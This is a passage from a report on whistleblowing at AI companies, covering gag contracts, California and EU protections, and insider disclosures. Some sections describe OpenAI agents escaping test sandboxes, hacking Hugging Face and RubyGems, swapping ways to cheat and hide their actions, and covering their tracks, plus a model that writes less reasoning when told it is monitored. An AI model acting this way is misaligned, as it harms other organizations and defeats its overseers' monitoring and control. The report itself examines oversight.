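William Saunders, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in February 2024, had signed an agreement not to criticize the company in order to keep the right to sell his shares. OpenAI later told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he still thought an interview with TIME might cost him millions. He and Kokotajlo also said that broad confidentiality agreements made it risky to speak even without a ban on criticism. Ending the ban therefore removed the most outrageous part of the problem, but not all of it.

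Google DeepMind had a similar dispute in 2026. Some of its British staff have contracts that forbid them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that the clause became public in October, after two researchers resigned over Google's military work. On October 30, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google also removed the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts but left existing contracts unchanged.

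British law already voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, which is a report in the public interest about matters such as crimes or dangers to health and safety. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and suspected it was meant to intimidate people. It could well have that effect, since few people want to go to court to test whether their contract is valid.

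Owning shares in the company can keep employees quiet even without such a clause. If the public took a warning seriously and the government stopped the company from using its best model, the employee who gave the warning might lose a lot of money. Employees also don't like to upset colleagues they respect, and they can be afraid of getting into trouble even when they would hardly mind losing the job.

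### What Joe Carlsmith negotiated

Joe Carlsmith had written publicly about AI risk for years when he left Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, for Anthropic in November 2025. His new job was to help design the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He worried that working there would limit what he could say, so he settled the terms in advance:

- He needs Anthropic's approval for public writing that is specifically about his work there.
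- He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.
- He keeps the communications staff informally updated about the writing on AI that he is planning.

These terms are generous, and Carlsmith used the freedom immediately. In the post announcing his move, he says that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important role in it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and the published version still includes these claims.

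But if he worked at the imagined company on the same terms, he could tell outsiders very little about the new model. He could argue that no company should use a powerful model internally before testing it properly, but he couldn't reveal that his own company was doing so, because that would be confidential. The agreement protects his opinions, most of which outsiders could have heard if he had stayed at Open Philanthropy, while the visibility argument depends on facts they couldn't get elsewhere.

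Carlsmith still expected some difficulties. He mentioned informal pressure, lack of time, and the possibility that outsiders would scrutinize his views differently once he worked for an AI company. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford both to leave and to see Anthropic's shares lose value, and he said that being unable to write would be a strong reason to leave. That seems sensible, but a less established person might not get the same terms. He was already a well-known writer, and he negotiated before starting, when he could most easily turn the job down.

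### What California protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on this. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to those companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Any employee of such a company is protected when reporting a violation of the law to a government agency. According to LawAI, violations include failing to report a serious safety incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risks, and breaking the company's own published safety framework. Employees can therefore report more when their company's framework makes precise promises.

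Only "covered employees" have protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. These are people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the definition probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could read it more narrowly. An engineer who keeps training runs going might not qualify, even if they see a danger. Contractors don't qualify, although companies often use them to test models for dangers. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

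The danger also has to be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
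- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, allows covered employees to take such a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate. A company can't use a contract to stop them. LawAI is unsure whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law does not explicitly protect employees who tell the public, even when the danger is imminent.

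Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, with monthly updates to the sender on what the company is doing about the report and quarterly updates to its directors. This could get a concern past an obstructive manager, but it doesn't inform outsiders. LawAI warns that the company could probably work out who sent a report, and that nothing explicitly forbids it from trying.

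If a company punishes a covered employee for a protected report, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This is strong protection for covered employees, but the state's own fine is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for an AI company.

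### Protection in Europe and in Congress

European law works differently. According to the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks. An employee who thinks a company is neglecting one of these risks may therefore be able to report a breach of the law without having to predict 50 deaths.

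The EU's whistleblower directive has protected reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Digital Magazin's *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit* notes that the directive also covers former employees, job applicants and contractors, and that the company has to prove that a later dismissal had nothing to do with the report. The directive doesn't protect someone who hacks into a system to get evidence. In limited circumstances, it also protects people who go public, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act.

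Staff and contractors can report to the European Commission's AI Office through an online inbox, where they can also answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office should confirm receipt within seven working days and give feedback on its response within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Three months is longer than the lead Shlegeris thinks insiders have over him. An American employee could perhaps use the inbox too, but EU law would probably do little to protect someone fired in San Francisco.

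Congress has not passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI. The most important proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would cover employees, former employees and contractors. They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security even if the company had broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues note that a similar standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

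In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September, Grassley also tried to speed up his own bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, but the bill was still pending in November. The House had passed its version of the defence bill in July, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes an impasse in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on December 1 lawmakers were still pushing to add measures on chip exports to the year-end defence bill. If the whistleblower protections don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce them.

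### Would a stock-market listing help?

A stock market listing would give employees more protection when they report that their company is deceiving investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report securities fraud and certain other frauds to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Employees of private companies can also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC can pay rewards for their reports and forbids contracts that would stop people from reporting to it.

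This could matter for safety if a company told investors something false. Suppose the imagined company's prospectus said that it tested every model thoroughly before staff could use it. The researcher would know this was untrue and could argue that investors would have wanted to know. But if the prospectus disclosed that the company's models might escape its control and cause a catastrophe, the researcher would have no fraud to report.

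A stock market listing would probably make private conversation harder. Companies preparing to sell shares often tell staff to say as little as possible about the business, because securities law restricts how they can promote the offering. Once the shares trade, news of a powerful unreleased model could affect their price. If an employee tips off a friend who then buys shares, both could face insider trading charges. But staff who can sell their shares on an open market have less to fear from their employer than Saunders did, because his employer controlled when and to whom he could sell.

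### Serious warnings that break no law

Companies can legally keep secret some of the information that outsiders most want. If the researcher in the imagined case told a newspaper that AI was now doing most of the company's research and that progress had tripled, California whistleblower law would not protect them. Even a covered employee who told the attorney general the same thing would have to explain how these changes created a specific danger of mass death or enormous damage, which might be true but would be hard to prove.

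A model design that makes dangerous behaviour harder to monitor, which is what worried people about Astra, raises the same problem. An employee might have nothing unlawful to report unless the company had misled the public about the design or promised in its safety framework not to use such a design. SB 53 also excludes the risk that a person will direct a model to carry out a cyberattack, no matter how many people it could harm, so an employee who thought a model would make such attacks easy could have no protection for saying so.

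Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee if one had foreseen the hack of Hugging Face and warned the government. SB 53 covers cyberattacks by models acting alone, but the employee would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that the damage could exceed $1 billion or that more than 50 people could be killed or badly hurt. People usually learn how bad a new kind of accident can be only after it has happened.

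Laws in Britain and New York protect employees who warn about dangers to health and safety, even when nobody has broken the law. A researcher in London may therefore have more protection when warning about a legal but dangerous project than an engineer doing the same work in San Francisco.

### Access, timing and proof

Critics of the visibility argument have three main objections to relying on a new employee to warn the world. The company may not tell the employee anything important, the employee may get only one chance to speak, and outsiders may not recognize the evidence as serious.

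The objection about access is the hardest to answer. AI companies know that staff leak, so they can limit the most sensitive information to senior people and restrict it further as the stakes rise. An employee who never hears about a secret project can't tell outsiders about it, however often they talk and whatever legal protection the employee has.

Access to information doesn't always depend on seniority. A fairly junior person who tests models may see a failed test before any executive does. Journalists and regulators can also combine what several employees know, even if none of them understands the whole story. One might know that the company had delayed a release, another that a large amount of computing power had gone to an unnamed project, and a third that a safety test had failed. But this works only if enough of them are willing to talk, and it would probably fail if only 30 carefully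 chosen people knew about a project.

The objection about timing applies mainly to resignations and to reports or leaks that the company can trace. An employee can resign only once, and a known whistleblower may keep their job but lose access to anything sensitive. Employees therefore have a reason to wait for stronger evidence, and they could easily wait too long. In the imagined case, the researcher might wait for the next round of safety tests while the model spends those weeks helping to build its successor.

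Employees can usually keep informing outsiders through ordinary conversation, papers, and public statements that their employer allows. They can also make repeated anonymous reports or leaks, but each one might expose them. If the risk of getting caught were 5% each time, someone who leaked ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting caught at least once. The risk might also grow with each leak, because earlier leaks could help the company trace the source.

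The third objection is that there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious. Critics think the public evidence is already alarming but has not stopped the companies, so it is hard to say what further evidence would. An employee horrified by an internal result may find that officials regard it as one more technical dispute. A friend who believes the employee without proof then has the same difficulty convincing anyone else.

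The main advantage of telling regulators or journalists rather than friends is that documents can support the employee's account. Documents help most when they show that a company has broken a promise or said something false. An official may not be able to judge how dangerous a company's model is, but can understand a published promise to test models before internal use and an internal message saying that staff had started using one without the tests. In California, any employee of a large AI developer, whether or not they work on safety, has legal protection when reporting to the authorities that the company has broken such a promise in its published safety framework.

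## What have insiders at AI companies revealed, and what came out without them?

Between 2024 and December 2026, employees of AI companies told outsiders about restrictive contracts, a broken promise and a lot of private alarm, but about only a few hidden technical developments. Several of the most worrying events of 2026 came out in other ways, mostly because AI agents had left traces on other people's computers.

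### Contracts and a broken promise

The clearest success for insiders came in May 2024, when Vox exposed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. The story depended on details shared with a reporter by Kokotajlo, who, according to TIME, had worked on OpenAI's governance team. Outsiders could hardly have guessed those details, and OpenAI changed its policy soon afterwards. Few later disclosures have had such a direct effect.

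However, OpenAI had been using these agreements since at least 2019. Many people must have seen one when they left, but none made it public for about five years. The agreements themselves were part of the reason, but the case shows that a secret can last for years even when many people know it.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned the same month. The team was supposed to find ways to control AI much smarter than humans. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint that safety had lost out to new products. This was an opinion, though Leike was well placed to judge. Fortune soon reported that the team had never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. The promise was public and less than a year old, so the company couldn't easily dismiss the story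 as a disagreement about priorities. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team and said others would take over its work.

Outsiders also learned that many safety staff were leaving. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left, after interviewing Kokotajlo. This was useful to know, but departures are hard to hide for long. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks, had left the role weeks earlier. The source was his own LinkedIn post, in which he announced that he was now an intern.

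In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published the open letter demanding a right to warn the public. NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'* lists seven former and four current OpenAI employees, and one former and one current Google DeepMind employee. All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. Some of the 13, such as Saunders, had worked on safety. The letter said that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do and how dangerous they were, but disclosed none of it.

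Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained about this. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer also gave the obvious explanation, that the signatories' contracts forbade them to say more. That may well be true, but outsiders still can't tell whether a signatory knows something terrible or just has a strong opinion.

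### Warnings without secrets

Most of the insiders who have spoken under their own names since then have given warnings rather than information. In January 2025, Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced that he had left and called the race to AGI a risky gamble, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. The same week, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that OpenAI would soon abandon its promises about how it would handle the ads, according to Tech Brew (2026). Her complaint was specific, but OpenAI had not hidden the ads.

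Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026 got far more attention. He was not on a safety team. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had spent three years pretraining models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought many at OpenAI hadn't really understood what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they must get there first because nobody else would be responsible.

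Coxon's post revealed no hidden facts about a model, a test or an incident, but readers had other reasons to take it seriously. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that Coxon left about two months before he would have gained his Anthropic shares. More unusually, two senior current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of what he said.

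Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes this estimate. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to get one. According to Financial Express (2026), he also said that the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic had written in its latest risk report. He was worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

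Marks's remark is the nearest thing to inside information in these posts, because outsiders can't easily survey the senior staff of an AI company. The other opinions were not new. More than 1,300 employees had signed the July letter about slowing automated AI development, and Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. The news in September was mainly that people with a lot to lose would say this under their own names, including one responsible for alignment at the company in question. Officials can quote Hubinger by name, unlike the respondents to an anonymous survey.

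KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that the resignation caught the attention of lawmakers and others outside the field. Some OpenAI staff also became more outspoken. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes Balesni giving much the same estimate as Hubinger, and Korbak writing that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI fired both about three weeks later, for reasons it says were unrelated to their speaking out.

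Coxon himself had been alarmed by news from outside his company. He told the Wall Street Journal, whose story the Hindustan Times carried, that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack had been a shock to him. So an employee of one AI company became more worried because an outside organization had published what happened at another. (Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, argued the same week that a company could lose control of its AI without the public ever knowing.)

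David Robinson was in a better position than Coxon to reveal something specific. He had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for three and a half years and overseen them for 12 major launches, so he presumably knew what they left out. He also helped draft the framework OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is too risky to release. In October 2026, he explained in The Atlantic why he had quit. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems afterwards guarantees failures, which get worse as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports.

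Robinson used incidents that were already public as evidence. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* mentions the Hugging Face swarm and a model that got around limits on its internet access. Robinson's essay is a good argument about culture by someone who knew it well, and outsiders learned from it how an expert interpreted facts they already had. It doesn't show whether he knew of anything worse. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening its security and monitoring.

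### What anonymous sources revealed

Hidden technical developments came out almost entirely through anonymous sources. The best example is The Information's story about the technique that made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed a substantial decline in monitorability when it launched the model a few days later. In one test, telling the model that OpenAI was monitoring its written reasoning made it write less.

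The leak therefore gave the public less than a week's warning of the decline, but it was probably more useful for explaining the cause. Infobae notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, who disputed the story, gave no details and did not deny that OpenAI had used a technique of this kind. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, the story also said that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar approaches, which a document about one OpenAI model would have been unlikely to mention. That raised the question of whether the whole industry would give up on readable reasoning.

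Two other technical leaks in 2026, Altman's memo about Spud and Mills's report of unreleased models, concerned models that outsiders could not use. Neither leak had to come from a safety-minded employee. The memo went to staff generally, and somebody could have passed it to a reporter to impress the reporter or to make the company look like it was winning.

In November 2026, five anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders about weak internal security for years. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026), some of these warnings reached the board. One came in 2023 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team who feared that the Chinese authorities could get hold of OpenAI's technology. Details of these concerns became public only after police arrested an OpenAI engineer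 accused of planting a recording device in an executive conference room.

Part of the security problem was that OpenAI kept much of its code in one shared repository. Employees with access could read technical details of many projects, including some unrelated to their jobs. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems. But if Reuters' sources are right, ordinary OpenAI staff could find out more than critics of the visibility argument tend to assume. The obvious fix for the security problem is to remove that access, so this disclosure may leave employees less able to warn about other problems.

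### Incidents that surfaced without a whistleblower

The Hugging Face hack is the best-documented case in which outsiders learned of a serious failure without any employee reporting it. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without internet access. The models got around this by exploiting Artifactory, which supplied their software packages, and began looking for answers to the test on other companies' systems. By July 11, 2026, they were breaking into Hugging Face.

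On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's security monitoring picked up unusual activity on its internal systems on July 19. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21. Its first statement emphasized that its own security team had discovered the activity. That was true, but Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's monitoring detected anything.

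Outsiders then started looking for other incidents. In late August, a group searching the internet for signs of agents misbehaving, which included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters story from September 4, describes how the agents had used the site since May to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding what they did. About half had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The researchers also found that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards, which suggested that the company knew.

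Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the German incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face hack. Four people said some investigators had wanted a broader inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said the German incident did not belong in its report on the Hugging Face hack because the two were unrelated. The next day, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, OpenAI acknowledged the incident and said its practices for disclosing such behaviour "need to expand".

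In this case, the outside researchers could show what the agents had done, but only people with inside knowledge could say how long OpenAI had known and that it had argued internally over how far to investigate. It isn't clear whether those people would have spoken to Reuters without the researchers' evidence, though confirming a story was presumably easier for them than starting one.

A week later, researchers from the same group tied OpenAI to an older attack. On May 11, somebody had begun flooding RubyGems, which distributes software written in the programming language Ruby, with malicious packages. RubyGems noticed immediately, announced the attack and stopped new sign-ups for several days, but it didn't know who was behind it. The researchers worked that out four months later from traces the attackers left. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports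 that hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or as their author, and that the agents had opened 49 of the same files as the agents on the German wiki.

OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. It said they had used RubyGems to reach the internet for harmless tasks, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The researchers found that the agents had also tried to steal users' credentials, though it's unclear whether they succeeded. On October 1, a cybersecurity firm reported another case, in which OpenAI agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites. By then OpenAI was reviewing its records and warning the more than 100 affected organizations, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

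Anthropic found its own hacking incidents by checking old records. After the Hugging Face hack, it searched 141,006 test sessions and announced on July 30 that three Claude models had hacked into other companies' systems. A mistake had given the models access to the open internet. On September 9, it disclosed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the company did not notice it until August.

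The first review missed the incident because the AI agents Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked some. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026) adds that staff found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR. An outside inquiry thus helped Anthropic learn something about its model that no employee had known. According to Rai, the company then extended its review to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before.

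### What employees could have reported

Employees can't report what nobody at their company has noticed. In February 2026, an Anthropic employee, however willing to speak out, could not have disclosed the January hack, because as far as anyone knows nobody there was aware of it. More worried staff would not have helped unless one of them had happened to read the relevant transcript.

The same was largely true at OpenAI during the Hugging Face attack. The company had systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. From July 11 to July 18, no one at OpenAI seems to have known there was anything to report.

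But some people at OpenAI had seen part of the problem much earlier. The agents had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory since May 12. In late May, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using this improvised message board. In early July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. The investigation showed that they had compromised it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The people who led the response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, and the agents were back on the internet within days.

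A more safety-minded employee on the team that saw the message board might have made a difference by objecting more strongly internally and getting the tests stopped. It's harder to imagine them warning outsiders. In May, the evidence was that some agents had left notes where they shouldn't and gone online without permission. A journalist might have found this interesting, but few officials would have acted on it. Its significance became clear mainly because of what happened in July.

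The RubyGems attack is harder to interpret. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points out that OpenAI either still hadn't found the attack in its records by September or knew about it and decided not to tell RubyGems. Employees had nothing to disclose if OpenAI hadn't found the attack, but if it had, at least a few people could have told RubyGems and apparently did not. The German wiki case makes it plausible that OpenAI knew and chose not to tell RubyGems.

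Insiders also helped outsiders investigate the Hugging Face hack after it became public. OpenAI let METR examine some of its records, and METR brought in Greenblatt to help. Korbak, who worked on the collaboration for OpenAI, said he had raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access, while a vice president wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. The investigators found that about 700 agents had acted as a coordinated swarm and had often tried to cover their tracks. Greenblatt said the work would have been much harder without the models' written reasoning, which the three dismissed researchers were trying to preserve. The collaboration, which involved no whistleblowing, gave the public a more detailed account than any leak had.

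### How much of the record is technical?

The table lists the main specific facts that insiders, or unnamed people who were probably insiders, revealed about AI companies. It leaves out general warnings.

| Made public | What came out | Who revealed it | Kind | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's exit agreements | Kokotajlo, former governance staff | Contract | About five years after they began |
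| May 2024 | OpenAI's safety team did not get its promised computing power | Unnamed | Conduct | Within a year of the promise |
| August 2024 | Safety staff were leaving OpenAI | Kokotajlo | Staffing | Months |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind's limits on publishing research | Former staff, unnamed | Conduct | Unknown |
| March 2026 | OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud | Unnamed | Technical | Before the model was ready |
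| September 2026 | Astra's less visible reasoning | Unnamed | Technical | Days before launch |
| September 2026 | OpenAI knew about the German wiki | Unnamed | Conduct | Weeks after it found out |
| October 2026 | Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism | Staff protesting against it | Contract | Unknown |
| November 2026 | OpenAI staff had warned of weak security | Unnamed | Conduct | Up to three years |
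| November 2026 | Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unnamed | Technical | Unknown |

Three of these ten disclosures were about hidden technical developments. All three came from unnamed sources in 2026, and none is known to have come from someone who worked on safety. The people who spoke under their own names, including Leike, Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson, revealed no technical secrets. This fits the incentives fairly well, since it is much safer to give an opinion under your own name than to leak a secret under it.

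The count depends on what one considers a single disclosure, and somebody else could easily get four out of twelve, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact proportion. The quality of the three matters more. Outsiders learned little from the Spud memo except that a strong model was coming. The Astra leak was specific and important, but OpenAI admitted the main effect within a week. The report on two companies' unreleased models may be the most valuable, since outsiders might otherwise have kept judging progress by the public ones.

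Contracts and conduct matter too, though they are not the main concern of the visibility argument. If a company breaks its promises to its own safety team, an official should probably trust its other promises less. The exit agreements also helped explain why so few people had spoken before. But outsiders who hoped staff would tell them when AI reached a dangerous point would have found few such warnings in the first two years of this record.

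### What leaves no trace

This record could be badly misleading because it contains only what became public. If an employee's private warning to a friend worked, it would not be in the record, since neither of them has any reason to announce it and the employee has a good reason not to.

At least one such conversation is known. In summer 2026, Balesni and Greenblatt were both working on proposals that companies should avoid models with less visible reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about this, and that he removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it. Outsiders know about the exchange only because OpenAI later investigated the Astra leak and fired Balesni, so there may be hundreds of similar conversations that never became public, or hardly any.

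The public can hear about an alleged leak without learning what was leaked. In April 2024, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked, so outsiders can't tell whether it was anything they needed to know.

The table also omits secrets that the companies successfully kept, which biases the record in the opposite direction. It would show the same three disclosures by insiders whether the companies had four important technical secrets in this period, which would make three impressive, or 30, of which three is only a tenth. The companies may also have got better at hiding things since 2024, in which case recent secrets are less likely to appear in the table than old ones.

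The incidents found by outsiders are a biased sample as well. Researchers could identify the agents on RubyGems and the German wiki because the agents had written to public websites and often put OpenAI's initials in their names. Outsiders would have found nothing if the agents had been more discreet or had misbehaved only on the company's own computers. One example is the message board inside OpenAI, which first appeared in May. The public heard about it in August because OpenAI chose to describe it.

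## What happened when worried insiders worked under secrecy in other fields?

AI companies have had powerful unreleased models for only a few years, so some of their secrets may not have come out yet. With older secrets in other fields, it is easier to see who knew, who spoke up and whether speaking up helped, because archives have opened and court cases have ended.

### Objectors inside the Manhattan Project

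The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, strictly limited workers to the information their jobs required. Thousands of people in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operated machines that separated uranium without knowing what they were making. The scientists who designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, could talk among themselves much more freely. Most of the people who knew enough to object worked there or at the project's laboratory in Chicago.

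Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir published by the Nuclear Museum, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at the house of his mentor, James Chadwick, where he was living. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, was a guest and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat heard this only because he lodged with Chadwick instead of in the quarters for single scientists.

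By the end of 1944, it was clear that Germany had given up on the bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland. (Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British team at Los Alamos, really was passing secrets to the Soviet Union, and nobody noticed until years later.)

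Rotblat's objection thus reached Chadwick and some security officials, but he first explained his reasons publicly four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). The project continued without him, and according to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave it on moral grounds once Germany was no longer a contender to build a bomb. His example could hardly have encouraged others, since they thought he had gone home to look for his wife.

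Rotblat later asked himself why his colleagues had stayed. Many were curious whether their calculations were right and wanted to see the bomb tested before they debated its use, which left them three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. Some thought the bomb would save American lives, and a few feared for their careers. But most, he believed, were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

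Other scientists objected through official channels. In June 1945, a committee in Chicago led by James Franck warned that the United States couldn't keep its atomic discoveries secret indefinitely and predicted a nuclear arms race. It recommended against using the bomb to force Japan's surrender. Arthur Compton, the senior official who had appointed the committee, passed its report to the War Department. Days later, a panel of four prominent scientists, including Compton, reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

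In July 1945, Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, gathered 70 signatures in Chicago and Oak Ridge for a petition to President Truman. It asked him to tell Japan the terms of surrender and give it the chance to accept them before using the bomb. The petition never got through the chain of command to Truman. Szilard had succeeded in reaching President Roosevelt in 1939, before there was any project to keep secret, through a letter signed by Albert Einstein.

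None of these objections changed the decision. The public could not read the Franck Report until 1946, and the full text of the petition did not appear until 1963. People learned of the bomb from the government, which announced it after Hiroshima and published an official history within a week.

The scientists had a much better reason to keep quiet than AI company staff. Telling the American public about the bomb would also have informed Germany and Japan, and whoever did it could have gone to prison. Once the government had revealed the bomb's existence, some of the scientists became very active publicly. Rotblat, who knew from Los Alamos that a hydrogen bomb might be next, helped organize a travelling exhibition on atomic energy and later the Pugwash conferences, where scientists met to discuss nuclear dangers. Their inside knowledge eventually helped outsiders, but too late to affect the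 decision they had objected to.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

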